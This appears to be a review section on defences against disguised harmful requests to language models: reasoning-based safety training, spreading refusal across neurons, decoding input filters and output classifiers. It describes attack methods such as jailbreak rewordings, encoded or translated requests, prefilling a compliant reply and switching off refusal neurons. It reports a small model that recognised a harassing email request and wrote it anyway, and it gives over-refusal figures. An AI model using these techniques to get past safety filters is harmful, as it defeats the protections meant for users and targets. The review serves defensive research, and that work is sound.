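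The closest evidence for encoded text comes from Li and colleagues, who found that Llama 3 gave harmful answers much less often when it first wrote out the decoded request. They changed the procedure rather than training the model in the rules.

There is more reason to doubt that remedies work in other languages. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* suggests that a model trained to reason about safety only in English may not do so when it reasons in another language. Translating the reasoning examples as well as the prompts might close the gap. The post offers this as an interpretation of its results, not a proof.

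### Does the reasoning itself help?

Reasoning training can also weaken safety, as the rise in toxicity scores in some small reasoning models suggested. The most useful comparison of remedies for such models is in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The small reasoning models in that study could identify harmful requests almost perfectly but carried out most of them anyway. When a user asked for a sexist email about a colleague, one model wrote in its reasoning that the email could be harassment, then that it would write a sample because the user had asked for one. This looks like a case of competing objectives, since the model had identified the harm.

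In and colleagues attribute harmful answers to the order of the reasoning. Models trained on mathematics and code restate a problem and then solve it, with no step in between for deciding whether to answer. The researchers wrote 1,000 training examples, about 900 of them with harmful requests, to add that step. In each example, the reasoning restates the request, then judges in one sentence whether it is harmful, and stops there if it is.

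They compared this method with three others. SafeChain uses reasoning that a classifier has judged safe. *STAR-1* (2025) adapts OpenAI's idea by having DeepSeek-R1 reason about written safety policies. The simplest method, direct refusal, replaces the reasoning with a short statement that the model should not answer. The table averages the results for five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The second column covers six sets of harmful requests, including WildJailbreak, whose requests are reworded using tactics that real users have tried.

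| Training | Harmful requests answered | WildJailbreak only | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 88% | 0.6% | 63 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 68% | 78% | 0.4% | 61 |
| STAR-1 | 20% | 49% | 27% | 64 |
| Direct refusal | 9% | 14% | 30% | 59 |
| Added judgment of harm | 7% | 22% | 29% | 64 |

Reasoning about safety policies helped much less with reworded requests than with plain ones. After STAR-1 training, the models answered 49% of the WildJailbreak requests but 11% of those in a plain set. Training in direct refusal, which involves no real reasoning, led to the fewest answers on WildJailbreak. Its main drawback was a loss of about five points in mathematics and coding. In these models, safety reasoning was therefore more clearly useful for preserving other abilities than for increasing refusals.

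The new step also accounts for only part of the improvement. Without any safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 82.2% of harmful requests. Training on the full examples from In and colleagues reduced this to 14.3%, and training on the examples without the judgment of harm reduced it to 31.5%.

All three effective methods made the models refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests on average. The refusal rate depended heavily on how many of the training examples were harmless. With no harmless examples, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models refused about 84% of harmless requests. With 500 harmless examples instead of 100, they refused at most 2% but answered more than 73% of harmful requests. Tripling the whole training set to 3,000 examples worked much better. Both models then refused only 2.4% of harmless requests, and answered 10.4% and 4.7% of harmful ones.

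The remedy needs little computing power. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one graphics card, and the trained models used an average of 69 tokens per query, a quarter to a half of what STAR-1 needed. Although In and colleagues report good results on Chinese questions and news summaries, those tests measured the models' ability, not whether they would refuse a harmful request in Chinese or a request to summarize a page of abuse.

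Evidence from larger models on whether reasoning improves safety is mixed. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models and found that the three safest all reason before answering. But reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were among the least safe, and were less safe than the models they came from. The safest models also differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning, including how much safety training they received.

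That study also suggests that safety training is still shallow in some newer models. When the researchers supplied the start of a compliant answer, the attack success rate against one 2025 model rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. The user must be able to write the beginning of the model's reply for this attack, which ordinary chat windows don't allow.

Two other papers examine which reasoning examples carry over to new disguises. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training on a little safety reasoning made several attacks substantially less successful, though they often still worked. It concluded that training probably needs disguised requests as well as plain ones. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions that invite a careless answer. This improved resistance to jailbreaks in most settings and made later safety training more effective, but also increased over-refusal.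 The paper's theory links the benefit to how closely the surface changes in the training questions resemble those in the attacks, which fits mismatched generalization.

### Spreading refusal through the model

Safety training may also be fragile because it depends on too few parts of a model. In an open model, an attacker can find the neurons (individual units within a layer) that matter most for refusal and switch them off. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tested whether a model could learn to refuse without relying on those neurons.

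The researchers first located these neurons by comparing a model's activations on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts. They then trained the model to prefer safe answers while gradually switching the neurons off, starting with the most important. By the end, the model had to rely on other neurons to refuse. Finally, they switched the original neurons back on.

They tested the result on ten rewordings of 440 harmful requests, including slang, spelling mistakes, role-play and appeals to authority. Only the averages appear here.

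| Model | Reworded requests answered, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6% | 13.2% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1% | 33.0% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8% | 27.2% | 3% | 1% |

The training included no reworded requests designed as attacks, so the improvement carried over to new wording. Before the training, Llama 3 8B answered 41% of requests phrased as simple questions, 41% of those in slang and 43% of those with spelling mistakes. Afterwards it answered 19%, 17% and 18%. The model apparently became more likely to refuse harmful requests in almost any wording, so the improvement may have little to do with disguise. There is no separate result for the original requests.

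It is also unclear whether spreading refusal across more neurons caused the improvement, because the method trained each model on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and that alone might have helped. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the same training without switching off any neurons, but they report results only for an attack on Gemma's neurons, not for reworded requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the success of that attack fell from 0.71 to 0.52 with the training alone and to 0.23 with the full method.

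An older remedy called Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to divert internal states that would lead to harmful answers, did slightly better on the same rewordings. It lowered Llama 3 8B's rate to 16.1% and left over-refusal at 4%. With another remedy, Deep Refusal, the rate was 21.8%, but the model refused 48% of harmless requests. The over-refusal figures come from 100 prompts in a collection that also supplied harmless training examples, so over-refusal may be higher on unfamiliar requests.

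This change to the model adds no computation when it answers, but training needs extra memory for a second copy of the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't test translated requests, encoded requests or text-processing tasks, so their results cover only one of the three kinds of indirect request.

### Restating a request before judging it

A filter can put an encoded request into plain language before judging it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built one to protect a company's customer-service chatbot. If a user sends a Base64 request for an insult about a neighbour's wit, the filter decodes it. If a text does not decode as Base64, the filter identifies its language and translates it into English if it is Zulu. Otherwise it tries every shift of the alphabet and keeps a version that reads as English. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, then labels the result safe or unsafe,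 and the system blocks unsafe requests before they reach the chatbot.

Yang and colleagues tested their filter on 1,879 harmful requests disguised in ten ways. The filter can decode three of these disguises, and the others included role-play and similar jailbreak templates. The researchers also gave Llama Guard extra training on jailbreaks. Their filter blocked 94.05% of the disguised requests, compared with 57.65% for the best existing filter.

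Removing the decoding steps lowered the rate by 18.58 percentage points. If decoding made no difference to the other seven disguises, it must have raised the rate by an average of about 62 points for the three it covers. This is strong evidence that classifiers can judge many requests once they are in plain English.

The filter doesn't seem to block many ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues report a single score of 96.44%, which combines the share of harmful requests blocked with the false alarm rate. If this is the geometric mean of the shares of harmful requests blocked and safe requests allowed, the false alarm rate is about 1.1%. But the 2,000 safe requests came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so they don't show how often the filter would block harmless requests in Zulu. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a newer filter, uses pairs that could help here, such as a harmful encoded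 instruction and an encoded greeting that the user only wants decoded.

DecipherGuard's main weakness is that it covers only disguises its designers expected. None of its decoding steps would turn "egnops" back into "sponge". An English poem gives it nothing to decode, so the result depends entirely on the classifier. In a text-processing task such as translation, decoding may reveal that the supplied text is abusive, but it doesn't determine whether the model should translate it.

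*ExplainableGuard* (2025) handles a wider range of changes by using a reasoning model to inspect the letters, words, structure and meaning of an input and write a cleaned version. *INFUSE* (2026) tests a similar step in AI agents, asking a model to restate incoming text as "neutral, factual information only" to weaken hidden instructions. This could help when a model obeys a sentence that it should translate. But if the chat model sees only the neutral version of "Keep singing, you tuneless goose, and you'll be sorry", a moderator may get a translation with no insult or threat. It seems safer to give the restatement to the classifier and the original to the chat model.

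Simpler input filters also have predictable gaps. One kind flags text that is improbable according to a language model. This can catch strings of nonsense but would probably miss Morse code, which had lower perplexity than plain English in Liu and colleagues' tests. SmoothLLM, another defence that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko review, sends several slightly altered copies of a request to the model and returns an answer consistent with the majority. Using ten copies requires running the model ten times. The alterations may break a code that needs exact letters, but they would usually leave a poem readable.

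### Checking the answer

An output classifier takes the chat model's finished reply, often together with the request, and estimates how likely the reply is to be harmful. The system blocks the reply if the estimate passes a chosen threshold. Because the classifier scores the reply, it doesn't have to detect that the request was disguised. If a request written in verse produces a plain paragraph of abuse, the classifier can score that paragraph like any other.

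Output checks lose this advantage when the reply is also disguised. A model may answer in code, or a poem may contain an insult with no offensive words. A faithful translation causes the opposite problem, because the classifier may flag the abuse even though the user needed an accurate version. Output checks therefore work best for reworded or encoded requests that lead to plain answers.

Evaluations of deployed classifiers suggest that their performance depends heavily on the material. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful requests blocked by OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard fell by 24 to 37 percentage points when the requests were disguised. The classifiers judged requests, not replies, so they had to detect harm in the disguised text itself. Chu and colleagues compared OpenAI's service with human labels and found that it also makes mistakes on replies.

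False alarms also vary with the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters trained on written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions in one chemistry test and 26.05% in a harder one. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection but needed more computing power. These error rates are for chemistry questions and can't be applied directly to insults.

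An output classifier could handle text-processing tasks better by comparing the reply with the text the user supplied. It could then allow an accurate translation of a threat but block a version that makes the threat worse. Comparing the two texts would match OpenAI's rule on supplied text more closely than judging the reply alone, but it would be harder because the classifier would have to judge whether a translation had changed how hostile the text was. There seems to be no published trial of such a classifier.
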